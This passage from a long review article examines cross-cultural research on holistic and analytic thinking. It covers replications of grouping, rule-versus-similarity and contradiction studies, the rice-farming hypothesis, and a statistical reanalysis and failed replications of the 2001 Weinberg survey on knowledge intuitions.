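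One person may also explain behaviour in different ways at different times. In *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (2025), Chinese students shifted towards explanations from the situation after seeing pictures associated with Chinese culture, and towards explanations from character after seeing pictures associated with Western culture. However, experiments in which a brief cue changes later answers deserve some suspicion. In another of the Many Labs 2 experiments, words related to heat were expected to strengthen belief in global warming but had no effect.

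### Grouping by category or by relation

Suppose someone has to say which two of a monkey, a panda and a banana belong together. They could group by category and pair the monkey with the panda, because both are animals, or group by relation and pair the monkey with the banana, because monkeys eat bananas. In such tasks, Chinese participants had tended to group by relation and Americans by category. But researchers had usually tested the Chinese in Chinese and the Americans in English, so language might have caused the difference.

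In 2004, Li-Jun Ji, Zhiyong Zhang and Nisbett tried to separate the effects of culture and language. They gave triads of words to European American students in English, and to bilingual Chinese students in either English or Chinese. Even when tested in English, the Chinese students were more likely than the Americans to group by relation, so language could not be the whole explanation. Students from mainland China and Taiwan did group by relation more often in Chinese than in English. The language of the test made no difference for students from Hong Kong and Singapore, where people typically learn English earlier in life.

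This contrast has held up better than most. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, a 2024 study of Chinese farmers, notes that earlier researchers had found more relational pairings in China, Thailand and India than in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. The Indian result fits Nisbett's theory poorly, because India has a tradition of formal logic.

The farmers worked on two state farms, and the government had decided more or less at random who would grow rice and who would grow wheat. Each farmer matched pictures in 14 sets, for instance pairing a rabbit with either a dog or a carrot. The rice farmers made more relational pairings, such as rabbit and carrot, than the wheat farmers, although both groups were Chinese and lived in the same region. Traditional rice farming requires neighbours to share water and labour, so the result gives some support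 to the claim that social life affects thought. An average score for Chinese participants therefore depends on which Chinese people are tested.

The grouping task has no right answer. A zoologist has good reason to put the monkey with the panda, as does a zookeeper ordering food to put it with the banana. Anyone who understands both pairings can switch when the purpose changes. The task therefore measures only which kind of connection comes to mind first or seems more worth mentioning.

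Two projects have each tested one set of American and Chinese participants on several tasks from this literature, including attention and explanation. *Investigating cross-cultural differences in reasoning, vision, and social cognition through replication* tested university students and found few of the previously reported differences. *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks* tested adults recruited online, and its tasks included grouping, a story about a crime and a search for changes in pictures. Five of the twelve tasks produced clear differences in the expected direction, five produced none, and two produced small differences in the opposite direction. Replicating a difference on one task is therefore a poor reason to assume that a difference on another will replicate. Results with children are also mixed. Carstensen reports that American and Chinese children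 aged three to twelve differed in how they described pictures, explained behaviour and valued being unique, but that their preference for relations over objects developed similarly.

### Rules, similarity and logic

In 2002, Ara Norenzayan, Edward Smith, Beom Jun Kim and Nisbett gave people tasks in which following a rule and judging by resemblance led to different answers. In one experiment, people saw a drawing of a target flower and two groups of four flowers. All the flowers in one group shared one feature with the target, such as the length of the stem. The flowers in the other group looked more like the target overall, but no one feature was common to all of them and the target. The researchers asked some people which group the target *belonged to* and others which group it was *more similar to*. The participants were 52 European Americans, 52 Asian Americans and 53 East Asians.

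Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 7,396 people. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the single feature, which the researchers call the rule.

| Participants | "Belongs to" | "More similar to" |
|---|---|---|
| European Americans, 2002 | 69% | 69% |
| East Asians, 2002 | 70% | 41% |
| Everyone in Many Labs 2 | 64% | 44% |

The original cultural difference appeared only on the question about similarity, where European Americans followed the rule far more often than East Asians. Asian Americans came in between, at 46%. Based on the published statistics, the gap between European Americans and East Asians was about 1.4 standard deviations. But only 18 people in each group answered that question, so the true gap could be half as large.

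Participants in the replication resembled the East Asians in the 2002 study, although about seven in ten of the samples came from WEIRD countries. Given that proportion, people in those countries can't have followed the rule anywhere near 69% of the time when judging similarity. The wording of the question strongly affected their answers (*d* = 0.95), whereas it had made no difference to the original European Americans. The effect was weaker in less WEIRD samples (*d* = 0.56), though close to the original 0.67 among East Asians. The more WEIRD group therefore showed the larger effect, the reverse of the original pattern.

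Klein and colleagues compared the two questions rather than the two cultures, and their less WEIRD group was again a mixture of countries, so they did not directly test the gap between Americans and East Asians. Their result is still strong evidence against one half of the original finding, that Westerners stick to a rule even when asked about similarity.

Gregory Murphy, David Bosch and ShinWoo Kim came closer to such a test in 2017. In five experiments with American students and Americans recruited online, most answers followed overall resemblance rather than the rule. In a sixth, Korean students followed the rule when asked to classify and resemblance when asked about similarity, as the East Asians had done in 2002. The experiments therefore replicated the original finding for Koreans but not the supposed American preference for rules. However, the wording of the question made no difference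 to the Americans' answers, whereas it made a large difference in the WEIRD samples in Many Labs 2. Nobody has satisfactorily explained this conflict, which suggests that small changes in materials or procedure can matter as much as the participants' culture.

The team's experiments on deduction are more important for rationality because their questions had right answers. American and Korean students judged whether conclusions followed from premises. Some of the arguments were valid but had conclusions that were hard to believe, like the syllogism about whales that walk. Students in both countries were more willing to call an argument valid when they believed its conclusion, an error called belief bias. For valid arguments, this bias seemed to be stronger among the Koreans. Yet the two groups did equally well on abstract arguments, where they had no prior beliefs about the conclusions.

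That last result counts against any claim that Koreans lack the relevant logic. At most, the Koreans, like Luria's villagers, were less inclined to set aside what they knew about the world. Even this is uncertain, because Sara Unsworth and Douglas Medin reanalysed the data in 2005 and questioned whether they showed a cultural difference in belief bias. The participants were also students at selective universities. Ability affects scores on such syllogisms, so researchers would have to match the groups for ability to measure the effect of culture.

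### Tolerance of contradiction

In 1999, Peng and Nisbett made the boldest claim about logic, that Chinese people deal with contradictions "dialectically", by looking for some truth on both sides, while Americans decide which side is right and reject the other. They ran several kinds of experiment, most of which tested something milder than whether Chinese people accept a statement together with its denial. If Chinese people did accept both, that would be the best evidence anyone has of a people with a different logic.

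In some of their studies, Peng and Nisbett looked at proverbs. Chinese collections contained more proverbs with an apparent contradiction, such as "Too humble is half proud", and Chinese students liked such proverbs more than American students did. But people can like these proverbs without rejecting logic. "Too humble is half proud" is not contradictory once someone understands that too much humility can be a way of showing off. Similarly, English speakers quote "less is more" without believing that smaller numbers are larger. In 2006, Michael Friedman and colleagues argued that Peng and Nisbett's result may have depended on how pleasingly the proverbs were phrased.

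Other participants read about everyday conflicts, including a quarrel between mothers and daughters, and commented on them. The Chinese participants found fault or merit on both sides in most of their replies, while the Americans took one side in most of theirs. This fits the suggestion that direct disagreement had worse social consequences in China. Finding fault or merit on both sides does not involve logical contradiction, since a mother and a daughter can each be partly right, and an American family therapist would probably do the same.

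A third kind of experiment comes closest to testing reasoning. Students read one or both of two reports of research findings that seemed to conflict, then rated how plausible the findings were. In one pair, a survey of female students linked smoking with being thin, while a biologist claimed that heavy doses of nicotine often make people overweight. One report in each pair was usually rated more plausible than the other when each was read alone. American students who read both reports rated the more plausible one higher than Americans who read it alone, whereas Chinese students who read both rated the less plausible one higher than Chinese students who read it alone.

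Both responses are odd by the standards of probability theory, because evidence against a claim should lower our confidence in it, or leave it unchanged if the evidence is worthless. The Americans became more confident in the stronger claim after reading evidence against it, and the Chinese did the same with the weaker claim. On these results, neither group had a better grasp of contradiction. The reports also did not strictly contradict each other. For example, thin women may be more likely to take up smoking even if nicotine makes people gain weight.

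Philosophical and psychological objections appeared quickly. In 2000 *American Psychologist*, which had published the experiments, printed several replies. One argued that formal logic and dialectical thinking are compatible, and another that dialectical thinking belongs to neither East nor West. In 2015 Hugo Mercier and colleagues tested other interpretations of two of the experiments and added a third experiment of their own, with Chinese and French participants. The two groups behaved similarly, without the differences that Peng and Nisbett had reported. This was not an exact replication, because the original Western participants were American, but a contrast between Chinese and Western thought should also hold for France. Mercier and colleagues also pointed to earlier failures to replicate the results.

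East Asian and Western participants may still differ in what they consider polite. A person who thinks it rude to tell one side that it is wrong will look for a compromise, and may be slow to call a published finding implausible. To show a difference in logic, researchers would need to present two statements that plainly cannot both be true, and find participants who agree that they cannot but accept both anyway. None of Peng and Nisbett's materials provides such a test.

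### Intuition, deliberation or advice

If holistic thinkers trust experience and relationships, they might rely more on gut feeling or on other people when making decisions. The Geography of Philosophy project, which Stich leads with the philosopher Edouard Machery and the anthropologist Clark Barrett, looked beyond East Asia and the West. In a 2025 study, Igor Grossmann and colleagues in the project asked more than 3,500 people in twelve countries, from residents of very large cities to members of small Indigenous communities in the Amazon, how they would prefer to make a difficult decision. The options were to follow their intuition, think the matter through, ask friends for advice or go by the opinion of a larger crowd.

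In every society studied, people tended to prefer their own intuition or deliberation to advice from others. The preference was stronger in societies that value independence more and weaker in those that stress ties to others. This difference in degree is closer to the result for correspondence bias than to the alien ways of thinking of Stich's imagined peoples.

Participants were describing imagined decisions, and people do not always do what they say they would. Someone who values independence may say she would decide alone, but then ask her sister for advice. The answers also do not show that anyone reasons badly, because whether advice is worth having depends on the decision. The study is valuable mainly because it goes beyond comparing East Asians with Westerners. Comparisons of Michigan with Kyoto or Beijing can't show whether a difference is specific to East Asia or whether the Americans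 are unusual.

### Where the results stand

| Task | What it measures | Original result | Later result | Present standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing fish scenes | Attention and description | Japanese gave 60% more background information than Americans | Adults differed when telling a story but not when just watching; children did not differ when describing alone | Plausible for adults' descriptions |
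| Eye movements | Attention | Americans looked at objects sooner (*d* about 0.7) | No difference with the same pictures; mixed results with others | Doubtful |
| Rods, frames and large letters | Attention | East Asians more affected by the whole pattern | Mostly small differences or none | Doubtful |
| Attitude of an essay's author | Reasoning about causes | Bias of 2.47 in Americans and 0.74 in Japanese | 1.81 in WEIRD samples and 1.84 in less WEIRD ones | The bias is widespread; East Asians may make more use of reminders |
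| Grouping three things | Preference in sorting | Chinese more relational than Americans, even in English | Similar results in several countries; variation within China | The best supported difference, but no answer is wrong |
| Matching flowers | Preference for rules or similarity | European Americans followed the rule 69% of the time when judging similarity, East Asians 41% | Americans favoured resemblance; Koreans answered much as before | The American preference for rules has failed |
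| Believable and unbelievable conclusions | Deduction | Koreans more swayed by belief; no gap on abstract arguments | A reanalysis disputed the difference | Unsettled; no sign of a missing capacity |
| Conflicting claims | Reasoning about evidence | Chinese moved towards the middle, Americans away from it | Chinese and French participants behaved alike | Doubtful, and never a test of strict contradiction |

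## Whether a holistic or analytic style belongs to persons or to groups

Nisbett and his collaborators call all these answers holistic because they believe a single way of thinking produces them. If that way of thinking belongs to persons, a student who pairs the monkey with the banana should also notice more of the background in a fish scene, and explain a murder more by the killer's circumstances. Group averages can't show whether she does, so researchers have to give the same people many tasks and check whether their scores are correlated.

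### The same people on many tasks

In 2010 Jinkyung Na and colleagues, including Nisbett, published a large test of this kind. They used ten measures of cognitive style and ten of social orientation, meaning how far people see themselves as independent of others or connected to them. The measures distinguished both cultures and social classes much as the theory predicts, but the correlations among the measures within each group were negligible. In *If you find a correlation at the cultural level*, Gonzalez (2011) recalls that the team had started from a puzzling pattern of correlations.

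Noisy tests can also produce low correlations, as they do for biases. Some of Na's tasks had internal consistencies as low as .24, which would hide most of any link between them. Other tasks reached .96, so noise in those tasks does not explain their low correlations.

Later work makes noise a less likely explanation. Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2020), in *Culture and personality revisited*, tested 233 Americans and 433 Japanese from varied backgrounds and again found the usual cultural differences with negligible correlations. They then tested 485 Americans and Canadians twice, a month apart. Each person's pattern of high and low scores was fairly stable, which would not happen if the scores were pure noise. For example, someone who sorted holistically but explained analytically tended to do so both times. People apparently have lasting habits that are specific to the task.

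Lacko, Prošek and colleagues (2023), in *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, examined six common measures of these styles with 392 Czech participants. They dropped a questionnaire because its items were inconsistent with one another, and a test of drawing lines inside frames because scores changed too much between sessions and were higher for people who were good at rotating shapes in their heads. The four remaining tests used shapes hidden in larger patterns, or large figures made up of small ones. Scores for the same style on different tests should agree, but they correlated at .09 on average, no higher than scores for opposite styles (.11).

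Raw reaction times correlated more strongly between tests, at .31 to .41, but mostly because some people are quick at everything. On all three timed tests, people who did the analytic part fast also did the holistic part fast, with correlations above .8. Lacko and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to separate how efficiently someone takes in a figure from how cautious they are and how fast they press a key. The figures of .09 and .11 come from that model. The modelled scores were only moderately stable over a month or more, at roughly .4 to .8. Correcting for this raises the .09 to about .15, which is still very low for tests that are supposed to measure the same style.

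All these tests concern perception, so they can't show whether a person's style of sorting is related to their style of explaining. *Cultural variations in global and local attention and eye-movement patterns* extends the finding a little, because Czech and Taiwanese students' results with large and small figures did not predict how they looked at natural scenes.

Questionnaires give the best evidence for a general style. They ask whether people agree with statements such as "It is more desirable to take the middle ground than go to extremes." *Development and Validation of the Holistic Cognition Scale* (Lux, Grover and Teo, 2021) presents 16 items as a reliable measure of individuals. In *The AHS-R*, Aytürk, Göktaş and colleagues (2026) revised the questionnaire that had failed in the Czech study and found a dominant general factor among 631 Turkish participants. To get this factor, they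 removed the items about whether things change, on which answers ran opposite to the expected direction.

These results suggest that people's opinions about causes, compromise and context are fairly coherent. But people may not think the way they say they do, and researchers have often found that questionnaire scores are unrelated to performance on tasks. Aytürk and colleagues also warn against using measures of individuals to draw conclusions about cultures.

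"Holistic" may cover several different things. *Dimensions of holistic thinking* distinguishes responding to a pattern as a whole, relating a part to its context, and relating parts to one another. Indian, Hong Kong Chinese, North American and British participants differed in how much they did each. Encouraging one kind of holistic thinking affected only the tasks that called for that kind. It also removed the differences between the cultural groups, which suggests that they differed in habit rather than capacity.

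### A pattern that no member of the group has

One group can be more holistic than another on every task even if its members have no general style, as the invented scores below illustrate. Six people in Weston and six in Easton each do three tasks, and a higher score means a more holistic answer.

| Person | Weston: sorting | Weston: explaining | Weston: scenes | Easton: sorting | Easton: explaining | Easton: scenes |
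|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | **5** | **5** | **5** | **6** | **6** | **6** |

Easton's average is a point higher on every task, a difference of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. But nobody in either town is above their town's average on all three tasks, or below it on all three, and within each town the correlation between any two tasks is exactly zero. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) made a similar point with simulations that produced a set of group-level effects even though no participant's answers matched that set.

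Putting both towns into one sample would hardly reveal the difference either. If two equally large groups differ by *d* standard deviations on each of two tasks, and the tasks are unrelated within the groups, the correlation in the combined sample is:

*r* = *d*² ÷ (*d*² + 4)

For the towns this gives .08. Fendinger, Lou and Knowles, in *Looking for social class in all the wrong places*, repeat a calculation by Na's team in which the groups are 0.8 standard deviations apart, conventionally a large difference, and the correlation still cannot exceed .14. So cultures can differ even when the correlation among individuals is low, and such a difference does not establish a trait in individuals. The relationship between groups can even be the opposite of the one between individuals. Fendinger and colleagues cite American elections, in which poorer states voted more Republican although poorer people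 within a state were less likely to do so than their richer neighbours.

Real cultures may well work like Weston and Easton. French people are perhaps likelier than Americans to eat snails and to follow cycling, but nobody expects the French people who eat snails to be the same ones who follow cycling. Similarly, a society can make many holistic habits more common while each member picks up a different selection of them.

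This limits what anyone can infer from a person's nationality. Suppose two countries differ by half a standard deviation on some task. Someone from the more holistic country then has about a 60% chance of scoring above the midpoint between the two averages, instead of 50%. Also knowing that she paired the monkey with the banana does not improve this prediction. Adding up scores on ten such tasks would put the countries about 1.6 standard deviations apart, enough to guess which of the two a person came from nearly four times in five. But once her country was known, the total would not help to predict her score on an eleventh task.

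The result fits poorly with the theory of Nisbett and colleagues, who hold that attention influences beliefs about causes, which in turn influence reasoning. If this happened in each person's mind, people who attend more to backgrounds should also rely more on circumstances in their explanations. A defender could reply that the influence worked over centuries, through a society's customs and ideas, and that individuals now learn the results piecemeal. That is possible, but the theory would then be about history, and tests of today's students would bear on it only indirectly.

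In *Investigating the geography of thought across 11 countries*, Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2024) also looked for types of thinker, but found no group of participants with a strong preference for one style and a weak preference for the other.

### Interdependent social life

If styles belong to groups, something about the groups must produce them. In 2010 Michael Varnum and colleagues defended the social orientation hypothesis, according to which people who depend closely on others come to think more holistically. East Asia and the West differ in many other ways, so a natural test is to compare groups within one of them. A National Science Foundation grant that began in 2007 funded such research, with planned comparisons between northern and southern Italy, eastern and western Europe, American Catholics and Protestants, and the working and middle classes.

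Comparing northern and southern Italians removes most differences in language and government, and any difference due to the influence of Confucius or Aristotle. A difference in wealth remains, since the south is poorer. Confounding is worse in comparisons of social classes, because researchers usually define class by income and schooling, and schooling itself affects performance on reasoning tasks.

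A more direct test is whether more interdependent people within a society also think more holistically. Na's team found that they did not, although countries' average scores for social orientation and cognitive style were correlated, as the hypothesis predicts. *Differences in eye movements for face recognition between Canadian and Chinese participants* similarly reports that social orientation did not account for the difference between the two groups' eye movements.

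Experiments can remove systematic background differences between groups by assigning people at random. Ulrich Kühnen and colleagues asked Western participants to circle words such as "we" and "us" in a paragraph, and found that this made their attention more holistic. *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity* reports that a manipulation of this kind had no effect on several processes that vary between cultures. Neither result is strong evidence about the effects of growing up in a close community, because the manipulation is so brief.

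Fendinger and colleagues defend group-level explanations with data on 30,332 people. Income and education were only weakly and inconsistently related to how closely people were tied to others. But when the researchers used a statistical method to sort people into groups, a working-class group had closer ties than a middle- and upper-class group. The method formed the groups partly from those same ties, so the contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, and none of these measures concerned reasoning.

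### Farmers, fishermen and herders

Another explanation is how people make a living. Farmers have to cooperate and stay put, while herders can move their animals and decide for themselves. John Berry found that the Temne, farmers in Sierra Leone, were worse than the Inuit of Baffin Island at picking out a shape from its surroundings, but the two peoples differ in many ways besides how they make a living.

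Uskul, Kitayama and Nisbett (2008), in *Ecocultural basis of cognition*, compared much more closely matched groups on Turkey's eastern Black Sea coast. They tested 49 farmers, 51 people from fishing communities and 45 herders in 24 villages. The three groups shared a nationality, ethnicity and language, and did not differ in age, schooling, sex or marital status. Crews fished from boats, so Uskul and colleagues expected fishermen to resemble farmers.

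In one task, people saw a vertical line in a square frame and had to draw it in another frame, keeping either its length or its proportion to the frame. Herders were more accurate with length, and farmers and fishermen with proportion. A group that was merely more careful or better at drawing would have done better at both. Farmers and fishermen also grouped more objects by relation (glove with hand instead of glove with scarf) and relied less often on a single shared feature when matching flowers. Based on the published statistics, both of these differences were about half a standard deviation.

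The three groups differed in degree. All of them mostly grouped by relation and mostly followed the single feature when matching flowers, so it would be wrong to call the herders analytic thinkers and the other two groups holistic.

The herders were also poorer, but Uskul and colleagues adjusted for income. If poorer people tend to be more holistic, as the work on social class suggests, poverty should have made the herders more like the farmers. A bigger worry is that any other difference between the provinces of Artvin and Rize could have produced the results, since herding was a major activity in Artvin, while farming and fishing were the main ones in Rize. The researchers also inferred how interdependent people were from their livelihoods instead of measuring it.

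Men do most of the fishing and herding, but women in these communities gave much the same answers as men. Uskul and colleagues take this to mean that the main livelihood shapes the whole community, including people who don't fish or herd. Something else about the place could explain the similarity equally well.

### Rice and wheat

Thomas Talhelm and colleagues proposed in 2014 that rice farming, which takes about twice the labour of wheat farming, explains part of the difference between East and West. They tested 1,162 Han Chinese students from different parts of China and found that those from the rice-growing south were more holistic and interdependent than those from the wheat-growing north. Differences in nationality can't explain this result, and differences in written language and schooling largely can't either, but climate, local history or any other difference between north and south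 still could.

Hu and Yuan (2015), commenting on *Large-scale psychological differences within China explained by rice vs. wheat agriculture*, pointed out that much of the north grows maize. Talhelm's team had counted maize and soybeans as wheat, and some "wheat provinces", such as Jilin and Liaoning, grew more rice than wheat. Maize was as good a candidate as wheat for explaining the differences between provinces, since provinces that grew more rice tended to grow less maize (*r* = −.60).

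If the theory contrasts rice with all other crops, it predicts that people in the Middle East and Latin America should resemble Westerners, because they mostly grow wheat or maize. Hu and Yuan cite evidence that people in these regions are at least as holistic and collectivist as the Chinese. Hu and Yuan think the cause is more likely to be how much labour and cooperation a crop requires, and by that measure maize in modern China is close to rice. Their explanation still relies on interdependence, but not on a simple division between rice and other crops.

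*People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* removes more confounds than any of the earlier comparisons. It compares two state farms that are 56 kilometres apart, have nearly the same temperature and rainfall, and belonged to the same state organisation. The rice farm was built on uninhabited wetland. The other farm grew wheat because most of its land lies 50 to 100 metres above the river, too high to irrigate cheaply. Of the 234 farmers tested, only one was born in a province that mainly grows rice, so families had not brought rice culture with them. Climate, ancestry and self-selection are therefore poor explanations for differences between the two farms.

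But the difference in sorting was small, at about 0.3 standard deviations (*r* = .15), and it almost vanished without control variables or matching (*r* = .04, not significant). There is a reasonable case for adjusting. Older farmers were much more likely to sort by relation, and the rice farmers were slightly younger, which would have hidden part of a real difference. Also, although the government may have assigned families to farms almost at random, the participants volunteered after hearing about the study from their division leaders. Still, the researchers had not preregistered their analysis, and a result that appears only after adjustment deserves less confidence than one that appears without it.

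About 38% of the participants on the rice farm had grown no rice that year, because water shortages force the farm to rotate its crops. How much rice a person had grown made no difference to the scores. This agrees with the Turkish result that livelihood affects communities rather than individuals, though one year without growing rice would probably not undo the effects of a lifetime of farming. It also means that the study compares two farms, however many farmers took part. If one farm had a livelier village life for an unrelated reason, the same difference could appear. Researchers would need to compare many pairs of farms to rule that out.

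### Two regions and the rest of the world

The available data make it hard to tell which theory about the causes of these styles is right. *Culture and Attention* recounts that cultural psychologists spent over thirty years comparing mainly East Asians with North Americans. Kitayama, Park and colleagues (2009) complained that their field had paid little attention to differences between Western Europeans and North Americans. In a comparison of only two regions, rice farming, Confucianism, crowded cities and a difficult script could each explain the difference equally well.

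*Outside the "Cultural Binary"* warns that psychologists sometimes dismiss results from other regions as anomalies when they don't fit the expected contrast. Some results from the two regions usually compared don't fit either. In *Cultural Variations in Global Versus Local Processing*, Oishi, Jaswal and colleagues found that Japanese students paid less attention to overall patterns than Americans or Argentines did. The difference between Japan and the United States appeared again among 1,843 adults in nationally representative samples. In the eleven-country study, which included Ghana, Brazil and Armenia, a country's individualism was associated with both analytic and holistic thinking, although in theory it should favour the analytic kind.

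Differences within a country can also be as large as those between countries. *Historical Sustenance Style and Social Orientations in China* reports that Chinese Mongolians are more independent in social orientation than Han Chinese, and links this to how their ancestors made a living. In Talhelm's sorting tasks, American students typically chose the relational pairing about 60% of the time and Chinese students about 75%. The farmers on the two state farms chose it nearly 90% of the time, so they differed from Chinese students about as much as Chinese students differed from Americans. However, the farmers were mostly in their forties and few had studied beyond high school. Either age or education might explain the gap without any effect of rice farming.

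## The 2001 survey of judgements about knowledge and its failed replications

In a survey published in 2001, Weinberg and colleagues gave short stories to students at Rutgers University in New Jersey to find out whether groups have different standards of knowledge. The survey helped to start experimental philosophy, a movement whose members test philosophical claims with questionnaires and experiments. Nobody published a direct replication of the survey for more than ten years.

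### The stories

The best-known story is a Gettier case. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He is unaware that someone recently stole the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Students had to choose whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

Bob's belief that Jill drives an American car is true, and he has a good reason for it. But his reason is that she used to drive a Buick, and the belief is true because she now drives a Pontiac. If she had bought a Toyota instead, he would have believed the same thing on the same evidence and been wrong. Philosophers usually conclude that he does not know. Of the 66 Western students, 49 agreed, choosing "only believes", compared with 10 of the 23 East Asian students and 9 of the 23 South Asian students.

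Weinberg and colleagues had predicted the East Asian result from Nisbett's research. They expected East Asians to judge by similarity, and so to treat Bob much like someone whose friend still has her Buick. They expected Westerners to pay more attention to causes, and so to notice that the car Bob's belief was based on was gone. They had no prediction about South Asians, and looked at those students' answers only after seeing how the East Asians had answered.

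In another story, a falling rock knocks Charles out and rewires his brain so that he is always right about the temperature around him. He doesn't know this has happened. A few weeks later, he correctly believes that it is 71 degrees in his room. Philosophers use such stories, called Truetemp cases, to ask whether a belief formed by a reliable process counts as knowledge if the person has no reason to trust that process. Most students in both groups denied that Charles knows the temperature, but 32% of Western students and 12% of East Asian students said he does.

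Weinberg and colleagues suspected that East Asians care more than Westerners about whether a community approves or shares a way of forming beliefs. They wrote one version in which scientists sent by a community's elders do the rewiring, and another in which a meteor gives everyone on an island the same ability. As they had predicted, neither version produced a significant difference between the groups. But only 20 East Asians read the version with the elders, and only ten Westerners read the version with the island. In the version with the elders, 35% of Westerners and 25% of East Asians said that the man knows. The gap had fallen from 20 percentage points to 10, but chance could easily produce a change of that size.

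In two more stories, the main character is right but could have been wrong. Mike correctly identifies a zebra at the zoo, but he could not have told it from a cleverly painted mule. Jim has read evidence that nicotine without smoking does not cause cancer. The tobacco companies could have made up this evidence, but they did not. South Asian students were more likely than Western students to say that Mike and Jim know. The researchers also recruited adults in the centre of New Brunswick with McDonald's vouchers and compared those who had been to college with those who had not. Those who had not been to college were more likely to say that the character knows in the nicotine story and in a similar story about a zebra. Weinberg and colleagues had no firm explanation for these differences.

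Almost no students in any group counted a lucky hunch as knowledge. In the story they read, Dave sometimes gets a special feeling that a coin will land heads, and he is right about half the time. The students were asked whether he knew the coin would land heads on an occasion when he had the feeling and it did. Weinberg and colleagues used this story to check that students were not treating a feeling of certainty as knowledge, and suggested that the agreement might point to a core folk epistemology. But only eight East Asian students answered the question. None of them said that Dave knew, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30% among East Asian students.

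### What the survey was supposed to show

Weinberg and colleagues concluded that philosophers should not treat their own intuitions as a guide for everyone. They compared the usual method to a black box that turns judgements about cases like Bob's into rules about what people ought to believe, so different judgements would produce different rules. They therefore recommended asking philosophers who appeal to "our" intuitions whose intuitions they mean.

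Weinberg and colleagues described their results as preliminary and said that they only wanted to shift the burden of proof. One of several objections they answered was that majorities in both groups denied that Charles knows the temperature, so philosophers could side with the majority. They replied that psychologists treat gaps of this size as important, and that the two groups seem to respond to different features of a story. The claim about different features depends on the versions of the story with the elders and the island, where the samples were too small to support it.

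Another objection is that philosophers rely on considered judgements rather than first reactions. Weinberg and colleagues accepted that they had not tested judgements after reflection, though they pointed out that many students wrote brief comments explaining their answers. They saw no reason to think reflection would remove the differences, and they may be right, but they had no evidence for or against this.

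### Redoing the statistics

The appendix gives the counts for eleven comparisons and, for each, a figure called "p-exact" from Fisher's exact test. The p-value in this test is the probability that chance would produce a split at least as improbable as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. But the appendix gives only the probability of the observed split itself, so most of the published figures are too small.

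The coin story shows the mistake clearly. Two of the 61 Western students and none of the eight East Asians said that Dave knew. If those two students were a random pair from the 69, the chance that both were Western would be 61/69 × 60/68 = 0.780, which is the published figure. But this is the most likely result, so every other result counts as more extreme and the test should give 1.

The car story takes more work. Of the 89 Western and East Asian students, 30 said that Bob knows. If the groups did not differ, the probability that exactly *k* of those 30 were among the 23 East Asians would be:

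P(*k*) = C(30, *k*) × C(59, 23 − *k*) ÷ C(89, 23)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The actual number was 13, which has a probability of 0.0064. The published figure includes only this probability. The probability of 14 is 0.0016, and that of 15 or more is 0.0003. Two or fewer would have been just as surprising, with a probability of 0.0022. The total is 0.0105, so the difference is still significant, but less so than the published figure suggests.

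| Story | Groups | "Really knows" | Published figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Western, East Asian | 17 of 66, 13 of 23 | .006 | .010 |
| Car | Western, South Asian | 17 of 66, 14 of 23 | .002 | .004 |
| Rewired brain | Western, East Asian | 61 of 189, 3 of 25 | .020 | .038 |
| Nicotine | Western, South Asian | 7 of 66, 7 of 23 | .025 | .042 |
| Zebra | Western, South Asian | 19 of 62, 12 of 24 | .050 | .13 |
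| Nicotine | College, no college | 6 of 35, 12 of 24 | .007 | .010 |
| Zebra | College, no college | 4 of 34, 8 of 24 | .038 | .057 |

Both zebra differences are no longer significant at the usual 5% level, but the other five still are. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some significant differences by chance. A strict remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For the eleven comparisons in the appendix, a difference would need a p-value below .0045. Only the difference between Western and South Asian students on the car story meets that threshold, and it does so narrowly. Weinberg and colleagues also mention two comparisons without giving figures, and counting these lowers the threshold enough that none of the differences passes. The correction is often stricter than necessary, so this doesn't show that the differences were due to chance,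 but it does mean that the survey needed repeating before anyone relied heavily on it.

Even if the difference in the car case was real, the survey was too small to measure it precisely. East Asian students were 31 percentage points more likely than Western students to say that Bob knows, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 50 points.

### Repeating the car story

Philosophers mostly accepted the results and argued about what followed from them. By the time Seyedsayamdost set out to check the survey in *Reproducibility of Empirical Findings* (2014), it had hundreds of citations, and Stich had called philosophy's 2,400-year reliance on such judgements "a terrible mistake". Colleagues advised against the check because they expected the results to hold up and thought no journal would then publish the paper.

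Seyedsayamdost collected four sets of data between 2011 and 2012. For one set, students in classes at the London School of Economics read the car story. Of the 41 East Asians, 27% said that Bob knows, compared with 15% of the 79 Westerners and 15% of the 34 South Asians. None of these differences was significant. In an online survey panel, East Asians and Westerners gave almost identical answers.

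The exception was a sample of visitors to a Harvard website, who read the story with Japanese cars instead of American ones. Seven of 15 South Asians (47%) said that Bob knows, compared with 17% of 193 Westerners, and the difference was significant (*p* = .011). Seyedsayamdost thought the South Asian sample was too small to mean much. With 15 people, the true rate could be from 25% to 70%.

The London students were not ideal participants either, because about 86% of the answers came from philosophy classes, where students may have met Gettier cases before. Going by the published percentages, three of six East Asians and none of twelve Westerners in the other classes said that Bob knows. Eighteen students are far too few to establish a difference, and there was no difference in the online panel, which did not come from philosophy classes.

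Kim and Yuan (2015), in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*, stayed closer to the original. They used the same wording and the same two answers, approached people in person, and tested students at Yale, another university in the north-eastern United States. Among these students, 85.4% of 82 East Asians and 86.2% of 58 Caucasians chose "only believes". The two groups were also about equally confident in their answers.

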